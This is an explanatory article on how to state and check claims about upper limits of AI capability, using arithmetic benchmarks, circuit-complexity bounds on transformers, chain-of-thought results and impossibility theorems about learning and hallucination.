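# How to judge the upper limits of AI capability: resource bounds and task-difficulty comparisons

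## What a claim about an upper limit has to state

An upper limit on AI capability is a level of performance that a given kind of AI system cannot exceed at a given task. People estimate such limits when they decide which dangers to prepare for or whether a line of research deserves more money. They use two kinds of evidence. The first is the system's architecture, memory, computing power and training data. The second is how well systems perform on tasks of varying difficulty, often compared with people's results on the same tasks.

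Some disagreements about the limits of AI are smaller than they seem, because people mean different things by the same sentence. For example, some researchers have defended the claim "language models cannot do long multiplication" with good evidence, while others have built language models that multiply fifteen-digit numbers. Both can be right, but explaining how requires defining a few terms.

### Models, tokens and computing work

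A language model is a program that continues a text. It handles the text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The text can be split in odd places. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives 12345 as one token but 12346 as two, 123 and 46, which hides that the numbers are consecutive.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers that processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, and in each layer every position can use information from earlier positions. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine what the layers compute. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 117 million of them. Training adjusts the parameters, example by example, until the right continuation becomes probable. Inference is running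 the trained model.

One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one output token. The model runs again for each further token, with everything it has written so far as part of its input. It can therefore write intermediate steps and use them to reach its answer. This is called chain of thought. For 12 × 34, it might write 48 + 360 before 408. If it answers directly, it has to do the whole calculation in the few passes that produce the answer.

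Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so GPT-2 Small uses about 234 million FLOP per token. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained this model to multiply. The product of two nine-digit numbers took 19 output tokens, and the written working took another 246. Excluding the compute used to read the question, a direct answer takes about 4.4 billion FLOP and an answer with working takes about 62 billion, fourteen times as much. These figures cover only inference compute, not the training compute used to produce the parameters.

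Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

### The five parts

A ceiling is the best performance that a stated class of systems can reach on a stated task with stated resources. A claim about a ceiling needs five parts before anyone can check it:

1. The system. This may be a bare model that answers directly, a model with chain of thought, a model with tools such as a calculator, or any machine that anyone could ever build.
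2. The resources: parameters, training examples, training compute, and the tokens or FLOP available for each answer.
3. The task and the distribution of its instances. "Multiplication" can mean two-digit numbers or two-hundred-digit numbers.
4. The success rate that counts as doing the task.
5. The range of methods that the claim rules out. "No training could produce this" is a far stronger claim than "nothing tried so far produces this".

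Published research often omits some of these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Some of these papers cover reasoning models, which can write a long chain of thought before answering. Only 21.2% of the full texts on such models disclosed whether that reasoning was switched on, so readers of the rest cannot fill in even the first part of the form.

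### One claim in several versions

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) words the multiplication claim fairly carefully, saying that language models are generally unable to solve multi-digit multiplication without chain of thought. This specifies the system, but not the training, the length of the numbers or the required accuracy. A complete version would say that after standard training on 808,000 questions with their answers, GPT-2 Small without chain of thought cannot give the exact product of two random nine-digit numbers in even 1% of cases.

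The results of Deng and colleagues support this version, but they also show that a small change can make it false. The table gives the share of products that were exactly right, by the length of the two numbers multiplied.

| Set-up | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, direct answer, standard training | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, chain of thought | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
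| GPT-2 Small, direct answer, stepwise training | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, direct answer, five examples in the prompt | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought, five examples in the prompt | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

A claim about an upper limit has to state first which system it covers. Accuracy on nine-digit arithmetic goes from 0% to 100% once the model may write out its working. If the model has a calculator, whether it can do the arithmetic is no longer an interesting question.

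The stepwise training in the third row changes only the method. Deng and colleagues first trained the model with full written working, then deleted a few tokens of the working at each stage of further training until none remained. The finished model has the same layers as the one that failed and does the same amount of computing per answer, yet it gets 99% of nine-digit products right. So the claim holds for standard training but not for training in general. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) had already reported a counterexample to the general claim, a 12-layer transformer that outputs the product of two fifteen-digit numbers directly.

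The claim holds again for eleven-digit numbers, at least for this recipe. The stepwise method could not internalize all of the working, and direct accuracy fell to zero.

Resources are harder to specify. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, improved from 56% to 90% accuracy on direct five-digit products as its size grew from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Extra inference compute can raise or lower accuracy. Ni tested Google's Gemini 3 on number tasks, including multiplication, with minimal and high reasoning settings. The high setting raised accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, using 21 times as many tokens, but lowered accuracy on shorter numbers from 92.5% to 86.4%. That drop reflects the setting rather than the system's upper limit, because a system allowed to use 6,000 tokens can always use 300.

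A claim about an upper limit has to state the success rate it requires. The 2-billion-parameter MathGLM can multiply five-digit numbers by a 90% standard but not by a 99% standard. Small tests are often not enough to show which standard a model meets. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, sanand0 (2025) asked models for seven products, five times each. An update of June 2026 reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. But a model that gets a given product right only 55% of the time will still score five out of five about one time in twenty. The nine-digit pair is also a well-known curiosity, so its product may well appear in the training data. sanand0 also does not record whether the models could run code.

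In the first run of the same test, in May 2025, no model solved the nine-digit problem. But the marking script had rounded the expected answer, so it could have marked an exactly correct product as wrong.

### Reasoning from resources and reasoning from results

Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025) contrasts two ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from present capabilities and their rate of change. The other starts from first principles, considering the computing power and other resources of the human brain, the availability of training data, and what it takes to tell a system whether it has succeeded. Erdil argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks that current systems cannot do at all, he prefers first principles because there is no trend to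 extend.

His distinction also applies to ceilings, with one adjustment. A resource-based estimate derives a ceiling from architecture, memory, computing power, data or energy. A task-based estimate derives it from measured performance on tasks of known difficulty, or from comparison with people. Erdil also discusses task difficulty, but he means the resources needed to automate tasks, so his measure of difficulty is resource-based.

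Task-based and resource-based estimates of a ceiling can differ widely, as multiplication shows. GPT-4's results with chain of thought (77%, 44%, 3%, 0%) would put the ceiling for reliable work below four digits, and for occasional success at about seven. A resource-based estimate starts from the school method, which takes n² single-digit products to multiply two n-digit numbers. The written working in Deng and colleagues' data grew at about 3n² tokens (46 at four digits, 246 at nine). GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, which is enough for the question, working and answer up to seventeen digits. GPT-2 is much smaller than GPT-4, but it has room for far longer numbers than the task-based estimate suggests, and after training it multiplied nine-digit numbers without error.

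The resource-based figure also has weaknesses. Seventeen digits is the limit only for this way of writing out the working, and a terser notation would allow more. Having room for a calculation doesn't mean that training will produce it. Erdil supports his preference for first principles mostly by citing extrapolations that failed, and his essay has no comparable list of resource-based forecasts that came true.

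### Why a success proves more than a failure

A lower bound is a demonstration that performance reaches at least some level, and one genuine success is enough to establish it. A single failure does not establish an upper bound, which is a proof or argument that performance cannot exceed some level.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) illustrates the difference with a test in which models exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When a project named Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model's parameters did not change. The improvement came from better elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, sampling and further training to bring out what a model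 can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's result, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all. They are right that evaluations cannot prove an upper bound, but failures are still evidence of one. A task is more likely to be out of reach if many capable teams have tried different methods without success than if one person tried once with a poor prompt. The probability depends on how much of the range of methods the attempts have covered.

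An argument gives an upper bound only if it covers every method in the stated range, which can be wide or narrow. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) compares two such ranges. If someone may choose the parameters by hand, a transformer with chain of thought can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. If the model has to learn from examples and then handle longer inputs than it trained on, a theorem by Kraus and colleagues shows that, under their assumptions, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems. Multiplication is in that class, so the theorem does not rule it out.

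### Four things that people call limits

A proof of impossibility is the strongest kind of claim about an upper limit, within its assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores every internal value with a fixed number of bits. It proves that one forward pass of such a model can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can, and multiplication is outside that class. So for long enough numbers, no amount of training will let the model produce every digit of the product if it has a single pass for each digit and no written working. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that this limit depends heavily on the fixed number of bits. If the precision grows with the length of the input, the bound loosens to a class that contains multiplication. Neither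 result gives the number of digits at which failure begins, so the fifteen-digit success doesn't contradict them.

A supply constraint exists when something the system needs is too scarce or too expensive. Ni points out that long numbers and step-by-step arithmetic are rare in ordinary web text, which limits any model that learns from web text alone. Deng and colleagues got around this shortage by generating their training examples with a script. That works only where a program can produce correct examples, so a shortage of training examples may be much more limiting in a field such as medicine.

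Most supposed limits in public argument are observed plateaus. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers in the standard way. It learned the digits at either end of the answer but never the middle ones, and got less than 1% of products right. A 12-layer model did no better, but stepwise training took the two-layer model to 100%. The standard training process had caused the failure by settling into a state where the model ignored the links between distant digits. The plateau also varied under standard training, as Deng and colleagues got 29% from GPT-2 Small on numbers of the same length.

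Authors sometimes present a plateau as proof of a limit. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication because it failed when it had to sum as many as nine terms in one step. The paper's explanation is that six layers cannot represent such a sum. But a two-layer model from Bai and colleagues combined as many as sixteen digit products to produce a single digit of the answer. The tasks differ in format, but this result makes the explanation that the model had too few layers unproven at best.

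Finally, a forecast is a claim about what will happen by some date. In autumn 2024, Deng said in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, and that o1, OpenAI's newer reasoning model, struggled beyond nine digits. Going from these observations to a prediction that no model would handle twenty digits by 2027 would be making a forecast. It could turn out wrong without any theorem failing, or right only because nobody trained a model for the task. To be useful to others, the forecast would need a probability as well as the date.

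## Deriving a limit from the architecture

The previous section mentioned a proof that one forward pass cannot multiply numbers beyond some length. The proof required no model testing because it uses only the transformer's architecture, specifically how many layers it has, what each layer can read, and how many bits each layer can store. Most derivations of this kind replace the model with an equivalent logic circuit, measure the longest path through that circuit, and identify a task that no circuit with so short a path can do.

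### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its only input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is the time the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

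A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so researchers study families with a separate circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey where transformers fall among the standard classes of problem. Three classes matter here:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Polynomial size means at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. A gate may have any number of inputs.
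- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make it possible to count.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, one after another.

Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute the majority of n bits.

The problem of finding a solid object's orientation after n rotations shows why constant depth is a restriction. Applying the rotations one after another takes n steps. Combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about log₂ n rounds, which is 10 for a list of 1,024 and 20 for a list of a million. For any fixed circuit depth, a long enough list will need more rounds than the circuit allows, unless there is a cleverer method.

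### From a transformer to a circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turn a transformer into a circuit layer by layer. They assume logarithmic precision, which means that the model stores at most c·log n bits at each position of a text with n tokens, where c is a constant. This is enough to store any position's number (ten bits for 1,024 positions) but not enough to copy the whole text into one position.

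The main tool in the derivation is a lookup table. A function of c·log n bits has only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can have one AND gate for each possible input, with NOT gates before them to flip bits and OR gates after them to assemble the output. This circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size for any such function.

In each layer, every position compares itself with other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of what those positions store. The circuit does this as follows:

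1. It makes all the comparisons at once, by lookup table, in depth 3.
2. It adds up the n scores for each position. Adding n numbers needs majority gates and takes some constant depth, a.
3. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the stored value by the result, in depth 3.
4. It adds up the n weighted values, in depth a.
5. It applies the layer's remaining calculation to each position separately, in depth 3.

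Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a, and reading in the tokens adds 3, so a model with L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, the depth is 255 + 56a. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so one forward pass can compute only TC0 functions.

This circuit is too large to build, because Qwen-2.5-7B stores 57,344 bits at each position and a lookup table for that many bits has 2^57,344 rows. The construction shows how the circuit's depth and size grow with the length of the text, but it establishes nothing about any particular length.

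Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Transformers are quick to train because they process all positions in parallel, and the same parallelism keeps their depth fixed.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Membership in TC0 limits a model only on problems that lie outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal list several candidates, including solving systems of linear equations exactly, planning, and deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, but placing any of these outside TC0 depends on unproved assumptions. The result for linear equations, for example, assumes that TC0 is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta confirm is an open question. Complexity theorists generally believe that P is much larger, but a claim that relies on this belief should state it as a condition.

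The limits become unconditional if the number of bits per stored value stays fixed while the text grows, because then one pass computes only AC0 functions. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16. But 16 bits can number 65,536 positions, so logarithmic precision is arguably the better description for texts of ordinary length. Applying the unconditional result to a real model therefore requires a reason to assume fixed precision at the lengths in question.

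### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass starts from the result of the last one. Writing T tokens therefore gives T passes in sequence, and the longest path through the computation grows with T. The following results assume logarithmic precision. One comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the rest.

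| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only TC0 functions |
| About log n | Still only TC0 functions |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input, and nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

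Some rows hold for an idealised form of attention, which averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest.

The proofs for the last two rows make the model simulate a Turing machine, which has a long tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The model writes a token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The next step depends on the symbol now under the head. To find that symbol, the model adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and copies the symbol written then. One pass is deep enough for all of this, so a program that runs for T steps takes about T tokens.

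These positive results also need to be checked against realistic context lengths. A model that has room for 256,000 tokens and uses one token per step can run an n² algorithm only up to n of about 500, and an n³ algorithm only up to about 63. So a problem can be in P and still require a far longer chain than any real model can write.

### From a class of circuits to an accuracy

A problem lies outside TC0 if every shallow circuit gets at least some of its instances wrong. Someone estimating a ceiling usually wants to know how many. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

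ceiling(n, d, s) = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most n^s

Here x is a question of length n from a stated distribution, y(x) is its correct answer, and the circuit may use random bits. This is a ceiling in the sense of the previous section, and the system is any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times. Examples include a model that answers directly and a model that always writes exactly 50 tokens before answering.

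The paper's main example uses the 60 rotations that leave a regular dodecahedron looking the same, a set mathematicians call A5. The A5 word problem gives a random list of n of these rotations and asks for their combined effect. Blind guessing is right one time in 60, or 1.67% of the time. For long enough lists, the architecture's accuracy ceiling is also 1 in 60, apart from a negligible amount.

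A clock hand with 60 positions ends up in the same place whatever the order of its moves, so a circuit can find the position by counting them, and the ceiling is 100%. With A5 the order matters, and counting the moves gives no information about the answer.

The figure of 1 in 60 has to rest on a conjecture if precision is logarithmic. A simple program can apply n rotations in n steps, so the word problem is in P. A proof that it lies outside TC0 would also prove that TC0 is smaller than P, which nobody has done. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes the same situation for S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, of which A5 is half. The word problem for S5 is provably outside AC0 but only conjectured to be outside TC0.

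He and colleagues use the definition to show that if a finished chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on it, such as filler, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. This is because producing the filler and then answering takes a constant number of passes. Imitating the chain with a shallow procedure does not help much either. If a model scores 80% on long A5 lists, the chains that any shallow procedure writes must differ from the model's own by at least 0.78, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

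### Testing the figure on small transformers

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Models that wrote down the running product after each element were correct at every length. When the researchers replaced those products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy on A5 fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. After further training that rewarded only correct final answers, models still scored 1.4% to 1.9% on lists of 32 without the running products, compared with 71% to 80% with them.

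The results for models that never wrote a chain are more useful for estimating a limit at a particular length. During training, the researchers gave these models the correct running product at every position. A two-layer model could follow the product for about 8 elements, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110, so doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the length. An eight-layer model was still right 88.6% of the time on lists of 64, so an estimate of 1 in 60 would have been too low by a factor of more than fifty.

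The ceiling does not explain some of the failures. Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to chance on the clock-hand task, where the ceiling is 100% and models trained without a chain got everything right. So when accuracy collapses after erasure, it shows that this model relied on its chain, but the task may not require one.

He and colleagues also trained models to write only every k-th running product, and none of these did better than chance. They take this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but it is more likely that training failed to find the method. Writing every second product takes n/2 tokens, which still grows with the input, and combining two elements is easy for a network that can follow 30.

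The same caution applies to their test of full-sized models. They described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% right on lists of four and 29% on lists of eight. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. The depth of the architecture does not explain the failures without a chain, because a list of four is short enough for a tiny four-layer network to handle, and the models did equally badly on the clock-hand task.

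### Erasing the chain on mathematics benchmarks

He and colleagues then replaced the chains of four open-weight reasoning models with filler. The models were Qwen3-32B and three smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the four models' accuracy fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. On AIME, an American school competition with harder problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 69 points on the 2025 edition and 82 points on the 2024 edition.

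Shuffling the sentences in a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. When the researchers kept only the first half of each chain on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the kept half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. So when the model answers, it mostly copies a result it has already worked out.

After erasure, the models still got 13% to 33% right on MATH-500. He et al. describe this as the share of the benchmark that a model can solve without serial computation. That is right for these models as they were trained, but it is only a lower bound on what models with the same number of layers could solve this way. Further training might raise the score without adding layers, as stepwise training did for GPT-2 Small's multiplication. Nobody has tried anything comparable on MATH-500.

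A more basic problem is that the ceiling describes what happens as questions get longer, while MATH-500 is a fixed list of 500 questions. A large enough shallow circuit could store all the answers. To give the benchmark a meaningful ceiling, someone would have to define a family of problems that can grow in length, and nobody has done so.

### Putting numbers into the unconditional bound

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit without relying on an unproven conjecture. In their task, the prompt contains L tables followed by a query. The model has to look up an entry in one table, use the result to find an entry in the next, and so on.

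This is hard because the table for the final lookup comes first. Each position can use only earlier positions, so the model processes that table without information about which entry it will need. Later positions can read from the table, but each can receive only a limited number of bits per layer. The proof treats the tables as players that send each other short messages for L rounds, and shows that L rounds are not enough if the tables are very large.

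Failure is guaranteed when

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the units that make the comparisons) in each layer, d is the number of values each head handles, p is the number of bits per value, L is the number of layers and n is the length of the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads, 128 values per head, 16 bits per value and 28 layers. The calculation takes four lines:

1. H·d·p = 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344.
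2. Solving the inequality for n gives n ≥ 57,344^(2^112), because 4L = 112.
3. 2^112 is about 5.2 × 10^33, and 57,344 is about 10^4.76.
4. So n has to be at least 10^(4.76 × 5.2 × 10^33), which is about 10^(10^34).

The exponent has 35 digits. Even a single-layer model of the same width would need a prompt of 10^76 tokens. Using the exact table sizes from the proof gives a shorter prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B, about 10^(6 × 10^27) tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect score on this task for any prompt that could exist.

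The theorem is still important for what it shows about depth and chains of thought. A transformer with one more layer can do the same lookups while remaining very small, and a single layer is enough if the transformer uses a chain of thought.

### The gap in practice

Without its chain of thought, a real model can lose most of its accuracy even at lengths where no theorem applies. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did the size check above and then tested three open-weight models with and without room to write out their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.1% right when it had to answer within 32 tokens and 91.1% when it had up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. On versions of the problems with new names and numbers, it got 19.2% and 84.6%, so memorised answers do not explain the gap.

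The losses were larger on problems with more steps. Without a chain of thought, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 54% on GSM8K problems with one step (by the study's count) and 18% on those with four to six. With a chain, it scored 98% and 92%.

This small study has a single author, who registered the hypotheses in advance but had already seen some of the results. A limit of 32 tokens allows 32 passes and a line or two of working, so the low scores do not come from a single pass. Models with a chain also used far more computing power, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of that extra computation from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. Kurtulush predicted that a chain would reduce accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it did not.

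The programming results are unreliable. Qwen-2.5-32B scores 62.2% without a chain of thought in the main table, but its scores in the breakdown by difficulty average about 16%. For GSM8K, the two figures agree.

Kurtulush also misreads the gap. The study classes GSM8K as P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, because each problem is a sequence of dependent calculations. But the sequence has at most eight steps, and a circuit of fixed depth can do eight additions or multiplications in a row. No theorem in this section puts the ceiling for a single pass on GSM8K below 100%, so the gap of 68 percentage points reflects what these models learned to do.

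### Errors to check for

An asymptotic result holds for all inputs beyond some length, but people often apply it to the inputs they have, whatever their length. Chen and colleagues proved that for each model, there is a version of a compositional problem too long for it to solve, though a slightly deeper model can handle that version. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* draws a stronger conclusion from the proof, that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". Before accepting such a bound, a reader should ask at what length failure begins. If nobody can give a length, the bound does not limit performance on any particular input.

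Readers can easily mistake a worst-case result for an average-case one. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is a very long A5 problem and the rest ask for the first letter of a word. If the conjecture about TC0 holds, no shallow circuit can answer every prompt correctly, but the ceiling on accuracy is still above 99.9%. Complexity papers nearly always list problems that are hard in the worst case, so deriving an accuracy limit from them also requires knowing how often the hard instances occur.

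A proof that a transformer can express a function does not show that training will find it. He and colleagues have a clear example in A4 × Z5, a third set of 60 elements. A transformer could in principle reach 100% on it, but models trained without a chain of thought reached only 25% on lists of 128. They learned what counting can give, which narrows the 60 possibilities to four, and guessed among those. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* gives the same warning about its own positive results. Proofs of impossibility do apply to trained models, because training cannot find a function that the architecture cannot express.

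A limit on one pass also does not establish a limit on the whole system. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude from their result any model that reads back its own output, as every chatbot does.

A proof may cover a different kind of transformer from the one in question. Kurtulush cites a proof that transformers cannot compute parity (whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones). That proof applies to hard attention, a simplified form in which each position reads only the best match. Chen and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention can compute parity.

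### Looped models and latent reasoning

Some newer designs add sequential steps without writing tokens. A looped transformer passes the text through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that with about log n loops, logarithmic precision, and filler tokens as working space, such a model can do what threshold circuits of depth log n can. That is enough to solve the A5 problem, which takes about ten rounds of pairwise combination for 1,024 elements, so the accuracy ceiling on that problem rises from 1 in 60 to 100%.

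With more loops (log² n, log³ n and so on), these models approach the class NC, which contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Nobody knows whether NC is smaller than P. Filler tokens without loops add width but not depth and leave the model in TC0.

A latent-reasoning model feeds a vector of internal values back into itself instead of a token. He et al. show that a constant number of such steps does not raise the limit on what the model can compute. The same is true of diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft over several rounds, if the number of rounds is fixed. If the number of steps grows with the length of the question, the steps can substitute for a written chain of thought. Judging the limit of a new design therefore requires knowing how its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input.

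A model with a fixed number of steps can still handle long lists. A model with eight layers that loops at most 64 times has an effective depth of 512. Its accuracy ceiling on long enough A5 lists is still 1 in 60, but if the length it could handle kept growing with depth as it did in the small-transformer experiments, it would follow a few hundred thousand rotations before it failed. Those experiments provide only three measurements, which are too few to establish that the trend continues.

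## Checking theorems that say a capability is impossible

The proofs in the previous section apply to one architecture. Other theorems apply to every learning method, or to every program that a computer could run, and people cite them as evidence that AI will never be reliable or never reach human level. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many such results, under names such as undecidability, unlearnability and incomprehensibility. The mathematics is usually sound, but the conclusion about real systems often doesn't follow from it. Three questions help to find the gap:

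1. What does the theorem quantify over? "Every model fails on some problem" is weaker than "some problem defeats every model". In the weaker version each model may fail on a different problem, possibly one that nobody cares about.
2. Does the proof also apply to people? If it uses only properties that people share, such as having limited data, it cannot put the ceiling for machines below human level.
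3. How often does the forbidden case arise? As with the worst-case results in the previous section, any ceiling on accuracy depends on the answer.

### Averaging over every possible problem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, are about learning from labelled examples. As *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) recounts, Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. An argument against general AI can use them as follows:

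1. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to predict the labels of the rest.
2. Every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely.
3. So on average, no learner does better than random guessing on inputs it has not seen.
4. So no AI that learns from data can be good at problems in general.

Step 3 does follow from step 2. For example, if each of the eight possible three-bit strings is labelled 0 or 1, a learner that has seen five labels has three left to predict, and eight labellings fit what it has seen. Whatever it predicts, it gets all three right under one of those labellings, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. Its average over the eight labellings is 1.5 out of 3, whether it looks for patterns or tosses a coin.

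The weak point is step 2. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls the equal weighting of all distributions the crucial part of the argument, and this weighting amounts to assuming a world without patterns. There are 2^1,048,576 possible binary labellings of the 20-bit strings, and programs shorter than 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,000 of them. So nearly every problem in the average is a random table with no rule to learn, unlike recognising faces or predicting chess moves.

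*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for expected performance that doesn't require weighting all problems equally. The formula represents the learner and the world as two lists of numbers, each with one entry per possible problem, and expected performance depends on how well the lists match. A learner can therefore do far better than chance if its assumptions suit the problems it is given.

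Another version of the theorem is about a single problem instead of an average over problems. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that for any learner there is some problem that it learns badly. If the labels are random and the learner has seen at most half of the inputs, it gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least a quarter, so at least one labelling must produce an error that large. But this labelling depends on the learner, and a different learner might handle it perfectly.

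Both versions apply to people too. Someone who has seen five of the eight labels also averages 1.5 out of 3 on the rest, yet people learn plenty of useful things. The theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything, and they show that learning without assumptions is impossible. Step 4 would need evidence that the problems we want AI to solve have no learnable structure.

### A truth built to contradict the model

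A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no method can eliminate hallucinations:

1. A language model is a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its answer to any question.
2. Each question has exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if it gives any other answer to at least one question.
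3. It is possible to put models in a numbered list, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training.
4. For any such list, there is a set of correct answers that contradicts every model on it.
5. So every language model hallucinates, including those in the real world.

The proof of step 4 is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table shows how it works for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

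| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

The diagonal construction defines the correct answers so that they differ from Model 0's answer on question 0, Model 1's answer on question 1, and so on through an infinite list of models. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of all of Models 0 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

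Step 5 doesn't follow, because the proof defines its "correct answers" without reference to facts. If a model correctly names the capital of France, the proof can define a different answer as correct. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, but they have shown only that each model would be wrong in some formal world, which may not be ours. The "correct answers" they construct are also computable, so some other program gets them all right.

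The argument applies equally to people. If the table had a row for a person's answers, the constructed truth would contradict that person too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object that a model can decline to answer. They describe a system that answers only what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they restrict their claim to useful models, which must eventually answer something outside their training data.

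Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate, but only for base models, which are trained just to predict text. If a base model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on arbitrary facts must be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can avoid this bound by making the model less well calibrated, for instance by making it decline to answer more often.

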